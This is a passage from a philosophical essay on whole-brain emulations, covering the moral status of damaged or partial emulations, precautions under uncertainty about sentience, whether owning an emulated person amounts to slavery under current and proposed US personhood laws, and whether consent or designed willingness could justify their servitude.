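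A part of a brain run alone is the hardest case. Some people live full lives after surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cortex, so a large part of a brain can clearly support a mind. A patch of visual cortex that sorts photographs might support no experience. *Playing Brains* discusses a similar case in living tissue, DishBrain, a dish of neurons that researchers connected to the video game Pong, and quotes its makers' announcement that "we don't know what we're making". The legal scholar Henry Greely calls such systems "human brain surrogates", a term that Neuroskeptic, in *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, applies only to living tissue. An emulated brain region falls outside the term but raises the same question of whether it can feel anything.

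A gap in an emulation can also make suffering worse. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) argues that a system may suffer when it is averse to its state and cannot act on that aversion. An intact emulation in pain could complain or try to change its position. One that couldn't speak, move or remember what had helped last time would have fewer ways to get relief.

### "It is not a full person, so it is a product"

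The owner of a partial emulation might argue like this:

1. A full person remembers, speaks, learns and thinks coherently.
2. This emulation doesn't do all of these, so it is not a full person.
3. Whatever is not a full person has no moral status.
4. An owner may sell whatever has no moral status.

If sentience is enough for moral status, as nearly all philosophers who write on the subject think, step 3 is false. A mouse isn't a person, but torturing it wrongs it. *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (Metzinger 2013) quotes Peter Singer's view that drawing the line at intelligence or rationality would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour.

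Rawls's account runs into trouble earlier, at step 1. Someone can have a sense of justice and a view of what is worth doing without remembering last year, so an amnesiac emulation could be a person in his sense. A severely disordered one might not be, but neither is a newborn baby, and that doesn't make it acceptable to sell babies. A seller could reply that babies will grow into persons. But technicians might be able to repair the emulation, perhaps using detail in the scan file that the model left out. People with advanced dementia are also protected, though they will not regain the moral powers, so protection can't always depend on the prospect of having those powers.

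If a being's moral status comes from its relationships, step 3 fails whenever someone has the right relationship with the emulation. A husband might recognise his wife in her emulation, even if it no longer recognised him. The owner could not lower the emulation's status by keeping him away, for the reason given earlier about imposed isolation.

Some people think that all humans matter equally simply because they are human. A seller who takes this view can deny that the emulation is human, but a perfect copy would then also count as a product, so the emulation's gaps are irrelevant. This is the same as the argument from material and origin and has the same difficulties.

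The seller's argument is strongest if moral status comes in degrees. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and Bostrom, describes a dispute over whether humans have a "full moral status" that nothing could exceed, or whether a being with greater psychological capacities could have more. If status rises with these capacities, it might also fall with them. But a being with lower status still has some moral status, so step 3 does not follow. Anyone who ranks damaged emulations this way must also explain why the ranking doesn't apply to humans with the same capacities, since most people rightly refuse to rank humans like that.

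The argument would also give firms a reason to damage emulations, since a firm could delete a faithful emulation's language and then declare it a product. Bradley and Saad call deliberately limiting an emulation's abilities "stunting" and consider it wrong in itself, because it would be wrong to do the same to a human.

None of this protects an emulated strip of visual cortex that has no feelings or aims. But its seller would need evidence that it has none, and being only part of a brain is weak evidence on its own.

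### Metzinger's warning

Metzinger asks his readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee. A research team applies for money to breed babies with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits to study how they develop. Any decent committee would refuse. He predicts that the first conscious machines would be in much the same position as those babies. Because of their builders' mistakes, they would see and hear badly, move with difficulty and struggle to keep their internal states in balance. This would probably give them many negative emotions, some of which their makers might not recognise. They would also have no representative in any ethics committee, court or parliament.

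According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he had already given a version of the warning in 2003. The 2013 version includes the principle that nobody should create, or even risk creating, conscious suffering in artificial beings without good reasons. His *Artificial suffering* (2021) argues for a global moratorium.

Many blind and deaf people have very good lives, so impairment need not involve suffering. Metzinger's prediction therefore depends on the further claim that the machines would fail to regulate themselves and would have desires they couldn't satisfy.

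That claim is plausible for a damaged emulation. Because it is copied from a working brain, it might avoid some of the flaws of a mind designed from scratch, but if it had an adult's memories, it would know what it had lost. Metzinger also describes machines that understand their own situation and discover that they have a robust sense of self and are "only a commodity". In 2013 he thought this scenario extremely implausible, but a copied accountant with intact reasoning could make the same discovery on its first day if it saw its own price.

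The comparison with infants fits best for dependence. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from a definition on which one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A human emulation might depend on its owner in this way for its whole existence, even if it has an adult's abilities. A baby is as dependent, but it usually has parents who love it and legal protection from them if they don't.

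### Sandberg's rule and its costs

Given these doubts, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, argues that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, so that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He suggests giving such animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out their pain systems altogether.

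He extends the caution to humans. He told Live Science for *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". He thought it better, even for people with doubts, to assume that emulated people feel and have rights. Under this rule, the damaged accountant's owner has the burden of proof for each capacity separately. If the accountant has lost its language, the owner still has to assume that it can feel pain, unless there is good evidence that it can't.

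Sandberg himself saw that this could be expensive. If nobody may switch off a human patient in a certain condition, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his worry that researchers might end up with large numbers of emulated "patients" who use up resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. At $4,000 an hour, one year of subjective time for one patient would cost about $35 million. That cost might be a good reason not to start damaged emulations, but careful researchers trying to learn how to make undamaged ones would have to pay it too. It also gives an owner a strong motive to conclude that a patient feels nothing.

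The rule also has no clear lower limit. Suppose a student represents a human brain by a hundred simple units, one for each region. Read literally, the rule would require the student to treat the program as a human being, because the original is one. Sandberg doesn't seem to want this. He told Live Science that he once switched off his computer and wondered whether he had just killed the neural network on it, then decided that it was simpler than the chemical networks in the bacteria he stepped on. He thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about, but the rule doesn't specify how complex it must be. It also doesn't cover a blend, which has no single original, or an emulation of only one region of somebody's brain.

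### Putting numbers on the doubt

Another approach estimates how likely an emulation is to feel anything and weighs the possible harm by that chance:

expected harm = probability of sentience × severity × duration × number of instances

Severity and duration here mean how bad the experience would be, and how long it would last, if the emulation were sentient.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 instances of a damaged emulation of an accountant for eight hours each. There is a 10% chance that the instances are sentient, and if they are, they are confused and distressed throughout. If this state is a fifth as bad as severe pain, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.1 × 0.2 × 8 × 1,000 = 160 hours of severe pain. Putting one human through the same day would cause the equivalent of 1.6 hours, a hundredth as much.

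The duration has to be measured in subjective time. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that a digital mind could conceivably fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. If the firm ran its accountants at five times normal speed, eight hours of clock time would contain 40 hours of distress, and the expected harm would rise to 800.

All the instances come from the same file and run in the same way, so most likely either all of them are sentient or none are. At normal speed, the firm faces a 90% chance of doing no harm and a 10% chance of causing the equivalent of 1,600 hours of severe pain, a split that the average doesn't show.

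The formula is unreliable when the probability is tiny and the number of instances is huge. A billion phones might run the student's hundred-unit brain for eight hours. If somebody gives that brain a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and equally distressed, the expected harm is 1,600, ten times that of the accountants at normal speed, and the formula implies that society should worry more about the phones. If the chance is one in a hundred million, the expected harm is 16 and the accountants come first again. The ranking therefore depends on a probability for which nobody has any evidence.

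One response is to accept that a very small chance of suffering can matter a great deal if enough minds could be affected. Metzinger (2025) quotes colleagues who worry that someone could mass-produce conscious systems with a click of a mouse, and think that even a very low probability of vast new suffering deserves attention. Another response is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but any exact cut-off is arbitrary because it would count a risk just above it in full while ignoring a nearly identical one just below.

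### Proportionate precautions

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch asks whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither, rather than asking whether it is sentient or assigning it a single number. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence leaves a realistic possibility that it is sentient. It is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly change the verdict.

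It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk a candidate's suffering without asking what precautions would be proportionate. People may reasonably disagree about the answer, but they eventually have to settle on a policy. Suffering that occurs despite proportionate precautions, in the course of a defensible activity, is not gratuitous in Birch's sense.

On this approach, the amnesiac accountant would be a candidate if a faithful copy was one, because memory loss is weak evidence that feeling is absent. So would an emulation in a dreamlike state. Emma's first, incoherent stage would be at least an investigation priority. The student's program would be neither, however many phones it was on, unless someone found evidence that such a crude model could feel. The firm with 1,000 accountants would have to take precautions that fit the risk, perhaps by running one instance and checking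 it for distress before starting the other 999. It would not automatically have to spend $35 million a year on each damaged instance, though it might under Sandberg's rule.

Precautions against pain alone would be too narrow, because an emulated accountant whose firm had removed its pain system could still be lonely, frightened or bored. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a reply to Birch, points out that his criteria for finding sentience candidates focus on pain, although he agrees that sentience includes much more. It recommends adding his earlier framework, which describes experience along five dimensions: how rich a being's perceptions are, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at one moment, how continuous that experience is over time, and how much of a sense of self it has. These dimensions suit partial emulations well, since an emulation that can't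 learn might have rich feelings but little continuity, and a disordered one might have little unity.

Lakhany objects that Birch cannot avoid taking sides about what consciousness is. Birch accepts that reasonable people may believe all living things are conscious, but his criteria exclude plants and single cells because they require a kind of evidence that is irrelevant on that view. Without this requirement, every living thing would be a candidate and the framework would guide nobody, but keeping it means choosing some theories over others.

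The objection matters most for the simplest partial emulations. An emulation that has lost its memories but still asks for its children is a realistic candidate for sentience on any theory that allows software to feel. But theories of consciousness differ on whether a patch of visual cortex running on its own could be sentient, and whether its owner has to take any precautions will depend largely on who decides which evidence counts.

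## Owning an emulated mind: property, slavery and present law

An owner could take every reasonable precaution against suffering and still hold the accountant as property. Whether that would be wrong depends partly on what the owner has bought, which might be the computer, the work, the scan file or the running instance. A sales contract could easily treat these as a single item.

### What a buyer might own

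A hospital owns its ventilators but not the patients who breathe through them, and it may not unplug a patient to get the machine back. Similarly, a firm could own servers without owning the emulated accountant who runs on them. It could also own the accounts that the accountant prepares. Employers own what their human staff produce because the staff agreed to this in exchange for wages.

The scan file is a harder case. It contains the original's memories, and whoever controls it can start new instances, but it feels nothing while nobody is running it, so owning only the file is not yet owning a person. Courts might give the original little say over it. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California decided that John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctor had used his cells to develop a patented cell line, did not own the cells once they had left his body, though he could sue the doctor for hiding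 what he planned to do with them. A court that treated brain scans like Moore's cells would come close to the ruling in *Lena*.

The running instance is the one that might be somebody. In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven "incidents" that normally come with full ownership of a thing. Most are rights, but a few are burdens or limits. The table shows how they apply to the accountant.

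| Honoré's incident | What it means for a running accountant | Does an ordinary employer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Sole control over where it runs and whom it can contact | No |
| Right to use | Its services whenever the owner likes | Only for the agreed job and hours |
| Right to manage | Deciding who else may use it, and for what | In part, within the job |
| Right to the income | Keeping everything clients pay for it | Only after paying wages |
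| Right to the capital | Selling, altering or destroying it | No |
| Right to security | Keeping it for as long as the owner wants | No, staff can leave |
| Transmissibility | Leaving it to heirs | No |
| Absence of term | Ownership with no end date | No |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using it to injure other people | In part |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can seize it for the owner's debts | No |
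| Residuary character | When a lease on it ends, control returns to the owner | No, control returns to the worker |

An employer has weaker versions of several of these powers, so none of those powers alone amounts to owning a person. Even a sale doesn't always amount to ownership, since a football club can sell a player's contract to another club, but the player can still retire. An owner differs from an employer in having possession, the power to sell or destroy, and, as in the last row of the table, a claim to the worker's time once an arrangement ends. An employee gets her time back when her contract ends, but when a client stops renting the accountant, its time goes back to the owner.

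The economist Robin Hanson divides the powers differently in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He treats control over someone's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. He thinks the main reason to dislike slavery is the "full control" package, in which the owner holds all three and threatens pain to force people to do work they hate. He considers milder packages, such as owing a debt but choosing one's own job, much closer to what free people accept. That may be right for human debtors, but a lender who also held the accountant's file and servers could alter or delete the debtor, and would have most of the powers in the table whatever they were called in the loan agreement.

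### The legal definition of slavery

The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain notes in *Slavery Convention*, an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, that the convention aimed to end slavery in fact as well as in law. A further treaty of 1956 and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court use substantially the same definition.

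Read literally, "any or all" might make every manager a slaveholder. In 2012 a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners, including Honoré, addressed this in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, which make possession the foundation of the definition. Possession means controlling a person as one might control a thing, so that the person loses a significant part of their liberty for a period they can't foresee. Buying, selling, using, profiting from, bequeathing or disposing of a person under that control is an act of slavery, but making legitimate decisions about managing a workforce is not.

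If the accountant is a person, its sale fits this description closely. It can't leave, and its owner decides whom it may talk to and how long it will run. Calling the sale a software licence wouldn't change this, because under the guidelines the substance of a relationship matters more than its form. Passing a slave's condition from mother to daughter also counts as evidence of slavery under the guidelines, and an owner who copied an enslaved accountant would be passing on its condition in a similar way.

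A company also couldn't declare the accountant free and then make it work off the cost of its scan. The 1956 treaty covers debt bondage, in which someone pledges their services against a debt and the work either doesn't fairly reduce the debt or has no limit on its length and nature.

These rules all protect a "person", a word the 1926 treaty doesn't define. The owner's best legal defence is therefore to deny that the accountant is a person, which is much more promising than arguing that the owner's control is mild.

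### Four claims to own the accountant

Suppose that the accountant is a person, at least morally. Its owner might still claim to have acquired it fairly.

The company that started the emulated accountant could claim to own it because the company made it. John Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, as a farmer does by clearing a field. But he based this on the premise that everyone has a property in their own person. If the accountant is a person, it owns itself and its labour, whatever work the company did on the servers. The company might reply that its labour came first, because the accountant didn't exist to own anything until the company ran the file.

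Parents could also claim to have made the mind before the company did. Locke was arguing against Robert Filmer, who held that fathers have absolute power over their children because they beget them. Locke answered that parents have no idea how to fashion a child's parts and fit them together, so God, not the father, is the child's maker. This answer might count against the accountant if an engineer had designed the mind, but a company that copies a brain is more like the father. It could succeed, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, without understanding how the parts produce a mind, and the wiring it copies came from decades of somebody else's life.

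Schwitzgebel and Garza make the parent's case without relying on God. They imagine a couple whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. The couple then decide to spend the money on a boat instead of on him, and since nobody else can take him, they kill him painlessly. In their defense, they say that he had a happy life, and that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. This obviously doesn't excuse the killing. Nor can a company justify owning the accountant by saying that it would never have started it otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the maker of such a being has extra duties to it, because the maker is responsible for its existence and for much of what it is like.

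"I bought it" is no stronger, because sellers can pass on only what they have. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith normally has to give it back and pursue the thief for the money. If the company never owned the accountant, the buyer has a claim against the company. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that a buyer who launches such a being takes on duties much like the maker's. The buyer might still want compensation if the state freed the accountant. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid slave owners £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. An owner could hardly insist on compensation under the 2012 guidelines, since states no longer generally recognise property in persons.

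The company might instead argue that the original signed the accountant away in a contract. If the accountant is a different person from the original, the original signed away somebody else's freedom, which nobody can do. If they are the same person, the original sold himself into slavery. Few legal systems would enforce such a contract, and John Stuart Mill, who otherwise wanted adults to be free to make their own bargains, thought this was right. A contract might still give the company rights over the file, much as a model can license her photographs. Consent might also justify some hard bargains, but not ownership of the person.

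Finally, the owner may be the original, who claims the emulation because it is a copy of him. He might, for example, have scanned his own brain so that a second self could do his job. He would have a strong claim to decide who holds the file, and perhaps whether anybody runs it at all. But a running instance has a life of its own, and it remembers agreeing to the scan as vividly as he does. Being born first doesn't make a twin her sister's owner, and if likeness gave ownership, the instance would have an equally good claim to own him.

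### A kind owner

The accountant's owner might treat it kindly, paying for a pleasant virtual house, giving it weekends off and never refusing its requests. Would she still wrong it by owning it?

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that an owned emulation is unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. "Arbitrarily" means roughly that the stronger party can act as it pleases, without having to answer to the weaker party's interests or opinions. The slave of a kind master has an easy life only because the master happens to stay kind. Unlike a free worker with an equally easy life, he therefore has reason to flatter the master, guess his moods and keep quiet about anything that might annoy him.

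A welfarist, who thinks that only how well lives go ultimately matters, can accept much of this. Anxious flattery is unpleasant and a master may turn cruel, so both count against slavery. But if the accountant is content and there is no risk that its owner will change, the welfarist has no objection left. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a related reply about freedom, arguing that a master's power reduces freedom by making interference likely, not merely by existing.

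With emulations the risk is hardly ever zero. The owner may die or go bankrupt, and then her heirs or creditors get the accountant. If the accountant asks to leave, she can also edit it so that it no longer wants to, which no human master could do to a slave. It will then report that it is perfectly happy. A welfarist who looks only at how content it is would miss the change. One who thinks that welfare is getting what one wants would have to decide whether the old wants or the new ones count.

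The welfarist case is stronger for simpler minds. In "Ownership and Justice for Animals" (2009), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argued that owning an animal isn't necessarily unjust, because ownership is a bundle of powers and the law can take away the harmful ones. He thinks most animals have no interest in freedom for its own sake, since they don't form and revise plans for their lives. That might be true of an emulated mouse, but it is plainly false of the accountant, who wants to give up accountancy and paint. A badly disordered human emulation might be unable to run its own life, but it could have a guardian, as humans in that position usually do. A guardian can't sell her ward, and she must use her powers for his good and answer to a court.

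Legal ownership is only one source of the problem. Suppose a family keeps a grandmother's emulation on a server at home, out of love, and charges nobody for her company. This probably isn't slavery, because the 2012 guidelines require an intent to exploit. But the family can switch her off whenever it likes, so on Pettit's view it dominates her. A law that abolished property in emulations would leave that power intact unless it also limited what server operators may do.

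### Bryson's case for owning machines

In her 2010 chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people design robots, choose their goals and own them, so people are responsible for them and shouldn't treat them as companions with claims of their own. Since we can choose what to build, she argues, we should not build anything to which we would owe more than we owe a tool. By "slave", a word she has since regretted, she meant a servant that is not wronged by being owned. She was therefore not defending what Pettit condemns, though readers sometimes think so because of the title.

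For most machines this is sensible advice. It stops manufacturers from blaming their products and people from neglecting one another for a gadget. It fits emulations badly, because the company doesn't choose the accountant's fears and attachments, which come with the scan. If a faithful emulation has its original's moral status, Bryson's principle implies that nobody should make one for sale, which puts her position near Metzinger's moratorium.

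Somebody might still build a mind that Bryson's rule forbids, and the rule doesn't settle what we would then owe it. It would be perverse to add a second rule that lets whoever breaks the first keep the result. The law wouldn't award a child to a company that had illegally bred the child for sale.

### Would present law protect it?

No court has decided a case about a human emulation. In the United States, the obvious law to apply is the Thirteenth Amendment, which since 1865 has banned slavery and "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. Unlike most of the Constitution, it binds private owners as well as governments, and its text doesn't specify who can be enslaved. In 2011 the animal rights group PETA sued SeaWorld under the amendment on behalf of five orcas. The next year a federal judge in San Diego dismissed the case, ruling that the amendment protects only persons.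 The accountant would have a better argument than an orca, since it has a human being's memories and can object to its servitude in words. But a judge who thought "person" here means a living human would reject that argument too.

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that American courts have consistently refused to recognise animals as legal persons. The courts' reasons include dictionary definitions and lawmakers' human-centred intentions, both of which would also count against software.

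Some states have tried to settle the matter by statute. A 2022 provision of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), bars "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" from personhood but lets corporations keep it. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a lobby group, defended the measure as protecting the right to "own and control animals, natural resources and technology".

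Utah followed with the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which forbids courts and legislatures to grant or recognise personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and the weather. Neither state defines "artificial intelligence". A lawyer for the accountant could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, because the wiring grew in a human embryo and the company only copied it. But a judge might well prefer the everyday meaning, which counts any software that thinks as AI, or might call the server an inanimate object. The Utah statute defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which wouldn't help the accountant. But that definition wouldn't settle the case, because the term appears only in a clause that excludes other organisms. If an emulation is neither AI nor an inanimate object, the statute doesn't apply to it.

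Tennessee's law leaves much less room to count an emulation as a person. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that since April 2026, "person" in the state's code has excluded artificial intelligence and any computer algorithm, software program, computer hardware or machine. An emulation is a software program even if it was copied from a human brain, so Tennessee laws that protect a "person" from assault or trafficking would presumably not protect the accountant. The sponsors had other cases in mind. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots that ran for office and robots that companies had appointed as chief executives.

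Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count North Dakota as a fourth state with a ban. Liebman, who reads the bill more closely, concludes that the legislature removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person". Alexander and Caviola found similar legislation in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The same article notes that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science.

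The bill with the most to say about owners is Ohio's. In the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, "AI" means any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and producing outputs by computation. That clearly covers the accountant. One might object that an emulation does more than simulate, but in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense it does that as well. If the bill passed:

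- Ohio would regard the accountant as nonsentient "for all purposes", whatever anyone later discovered about it.
- It could own nothing, and whatever it earned would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated it.
- A marriage between it and the original's widow would be void.
- Its owner would have to supervise it to protect people and property, but would have no duties to the accountant itself.

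Ohio's bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, had not left its House committee by August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, would also declare AI systems nonsentient.

Denying sentience goes further than denying personhood. Animals aren't legal persons in any American state, yet Liebman notes that many cruelty laws now protect them for their own sake. Idaho or Utah could likewise forbid people to torture emulations, or even to sell them, without granting them personhood. In Ohio, a prosecutor who charged someone with making an emulation suffer would have to contend with the declaration that emulations can't suffer, though a later legislature could repeal it.

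The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's statute in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the statute is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

### The case against personhood

Many people who oppose legal personhood for AI worry that if a machine can be liable for an accident, its manufacturer may try to make the machine pay instead. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gave this reason, and Bryson and two legal scholars argued in 2017 that powerful people could exploit personhood for machines. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility ("Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development", Catholic World News, October 2026). It isn't clear what he would say about a copy of a human brain.

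The worry is reasonable, but it is about who pays for harm, and the law can decide that without deciding who may own whom. Employers are usually liable for accidents their human staff cause at work, even though the staff are persons. Ohio could enact the parts of its bill that make owners and users liable and drop the part about sentience. Personhood might even help, since advanced AI systems would have more reason to obey the law if they had property to lose, according to an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that Alexander and Caviola describe. An emulated human would surely respond to fines much as other humans do, but only if it had its own money.

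Religious objections are harder to meet in this way. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, believes that only humans bear the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey wouldn't become human by learning to speak. The emulated accountant differs from the donkey because it speaks as a result of being copied from a person who did. Someone who locates the image of God in reason or conscience would have to ask whether a copy shares it, but someone who locates it in a soul that God gives to each human body can consistently say that a copy doesn't.

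Alexander and Caviola oppose blanket bans but take seriously the danger that one company could create a huge number of digital persons, all with the right to vote. The danger would be acute with emulations if a firm could copy its most loyal employee a million times before an election. That is a good reason not to give every new instance a vote, but it doesn't justify owning them. Foreign residents usually can't vote in national elections either, and they still can't legally be bought.

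## Consent and minds made willing to serve

Most people think hard or boring work is fair if the worker freely agreed to it, so a company that sells emulated accountants would like to tell its customers that the accountants agreed. This could mean that the original person signed a form before the scan, that the instance agreed after waking up, or that the company altered the instance's mind to make it willing before asking.

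### What the original can sign for

Scanning someone's brain without permission would be a serious wrong, so the company needs the original's consent. It is much less clear that this consent can commit an instance to anything.

The original can't sign away a different person's freedom, so the form could bind an instance only if that instance is the original living on in a computer. Even then, he would have sold himself into slavery, and Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce such a sale. In Mill's view, we normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and someone's choice is evidence that he wants the thing or can at least bear it. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice, and because he can't leave, his staying is no evidence that the arrangement suits him. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that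 a person be "free not to be free".

Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. On this view, people may give up their rights because those rights belong to them, and a state that cancels the sale overrules an adult about his own life. We already let people do things they can't undo, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Mill could answer that the donor keeps the freedom to make later decisions, which a slave gives up.

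Nozick's view helps the company less than it seems to. A man who sells himself hands over one life and has to live it himself. If the scan leaves the original alive, he can collect his fee and go home while the instances do the work. Only they would bear the consequences of his agreement, so his consent is poor evidence that they can endure the work. With present methods the scan would kill him, which raises a different problem, since a dying man might accept almost any terms that offered a chance of waking up.

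The company might prefer to compare the form to an advance directive, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed thoroughly happy, and supposed that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thought that following the directive would respect her autonomy, because it expressed how she had wanted her whole life to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this neglects the woman the doctors are now treating, who enjoys her life and may no longer understand her earlier wish.

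Even on Dworkin's view, the form would not bind the accountant. He gave Margo's earlier wishes priority because she had lost the ability to run her own life. A faithful instance still has that ability, so it can cancel the form, as a patient who recovers can cancel her advance directive. Margo's case is closer to that of a badly damaged emulation. If the emulation couldn't understand its situation, the original's instructions might be the best guide to its care, including whether to keep it running. But an advance directive is about the patient's own care and doesn't allow a hospital to rent her out.

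Parents also make choices for people who haven't agreed to them, such as where they live and which language they learn first. This is permissible because small children can't choose for themselves, but the accountant wakes up as an adult. Parents also may not create a child on whatever terms they like. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, agrees with Kavka that this is wrong even if life as a slave is better for the child than never existing.

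The original may still be the best adviser on what an instance will want, since the instance starts with his memories and tastes. But once the instance is running, the company can ask it.

### Asking the instance when it wakes

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. The same principle would cover a faithful emulation. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that informed consent may not be enough to protect a digital mind, even one as capable as a human adult.

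An instance's consent means little if it has no acceptable alternative. If the company deletes every instance that refuses, agreeing is like handing over a wallet at gunpoint. Even without a threat, the instance wakes up with no money, no home and no other employer.

A company with a scan file can also keep asking until an instance agrees, starting a fresh one each time and varying the greeting or the room. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one yes in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at the 299th attempt. The company can then copy the instance that agreed, and every copy will remember agreeing.

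This one instance's consent isn't obviously invalid, since employers also interview many people and hire someone who wants the job. But a person who turns down a job goes on living, while the company has probably deleted the instances that refused. Unlike human applicants, the instances also all started with the same character and the same reasons. If a friendlier greeting was enough to change the answer, the yes is weak evidence of what the accountant wants. Bostrom and Shulman worry about a related case, in which an unusually compliant mind copies itself to meet demand until its copies form an enormous exploited underclass.

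Consent is even harder for an emulation that can't form new memories. It might agree to a job at nine o'clock and by noon have no idea why it is working. Its owner would have to keep asking for consent, and accept a refusal even if the emulation had agreed earlier.

### The case for minds that love their work

Designed willingness is a desire to serve that a maker puts into a mind so that the mind will accept being used. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends it, although it seems like the worst of the three kinds of consent. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) argued against the few philosophers who had discussed the subject by then, most of whom thought that using intelligent robots as unpaid labour would be a new form of slavery. He develops the argument more fully in *Designing People to Serve*.

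Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. It can build with flesh or with metal, and it can give the person whatever built-in likes and dislikes the customer orders. He then goes through the buttons:

1. One makes an ordinary baby from a couple's DNA. This seems no worse than fertility treatment.
2. Another makes a person who is immune to the lure of tobacco and gets unusual pleasure from mathematics. Parents already try to bring up children like this.
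3. A third makes someone who likes nothing better than making other people happy.
4. The last makes someone who loves washing and folding laundry.

If it is all right to press the first button, Petersen asks, what makes it wrong to press the last?

Petersen disputes the view that the laundry lover isn't free because somebody else chose its desires. Nobody chooses to like food, either. He also points out that evolution might one day produce people with a strong built-in love of art or of helping others, and that the machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person acts freely, it would be odd to say that the duplicate doesn't, and he thinks the same holds for a love of laundry.

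Another objection is Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never use a person merely as a means. Petersen replies that a mind that loves doing laundry pursues its own ends while it serves ours, and that we would owe it dirty laundry to wash even if everyone stopped wearing clothes.

One might object that a person made to love doing laundry would have a poor life. Petersen doubts this, but he also asks whom we would have harmed. Before we made the laundry lover, there was no one to harm, and making a sculptor instead would have made a different person. It might be better to make the sculptor if we could make only one. But if we can make both, the laundry lover is an extra person whose life is worth living.

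Petersen's argument is strong, and he sets limits on it. He wouldn't defend making a person who craves dangerous tasks or is bound to be miserable. He thinks it would be wrong to force a servant to continue if it reasoned its way out of wanting to serve. He also admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something about the idea is "ethically fishy".

### The willing cow

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a cow walks up to a table, introduces itself as the dish of the day and recommends parts of its body. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is horrified and asks for a green salad. His companions tell him that it is surely better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that doesn't. The cow then goes off to shoot itself.

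If a mind's love for its task were always enough to justify creating it, it would be hard to see what is wrong with making the cow. Petersen says in a footnote that making it is probably impermissible, but he doesn't explain why.

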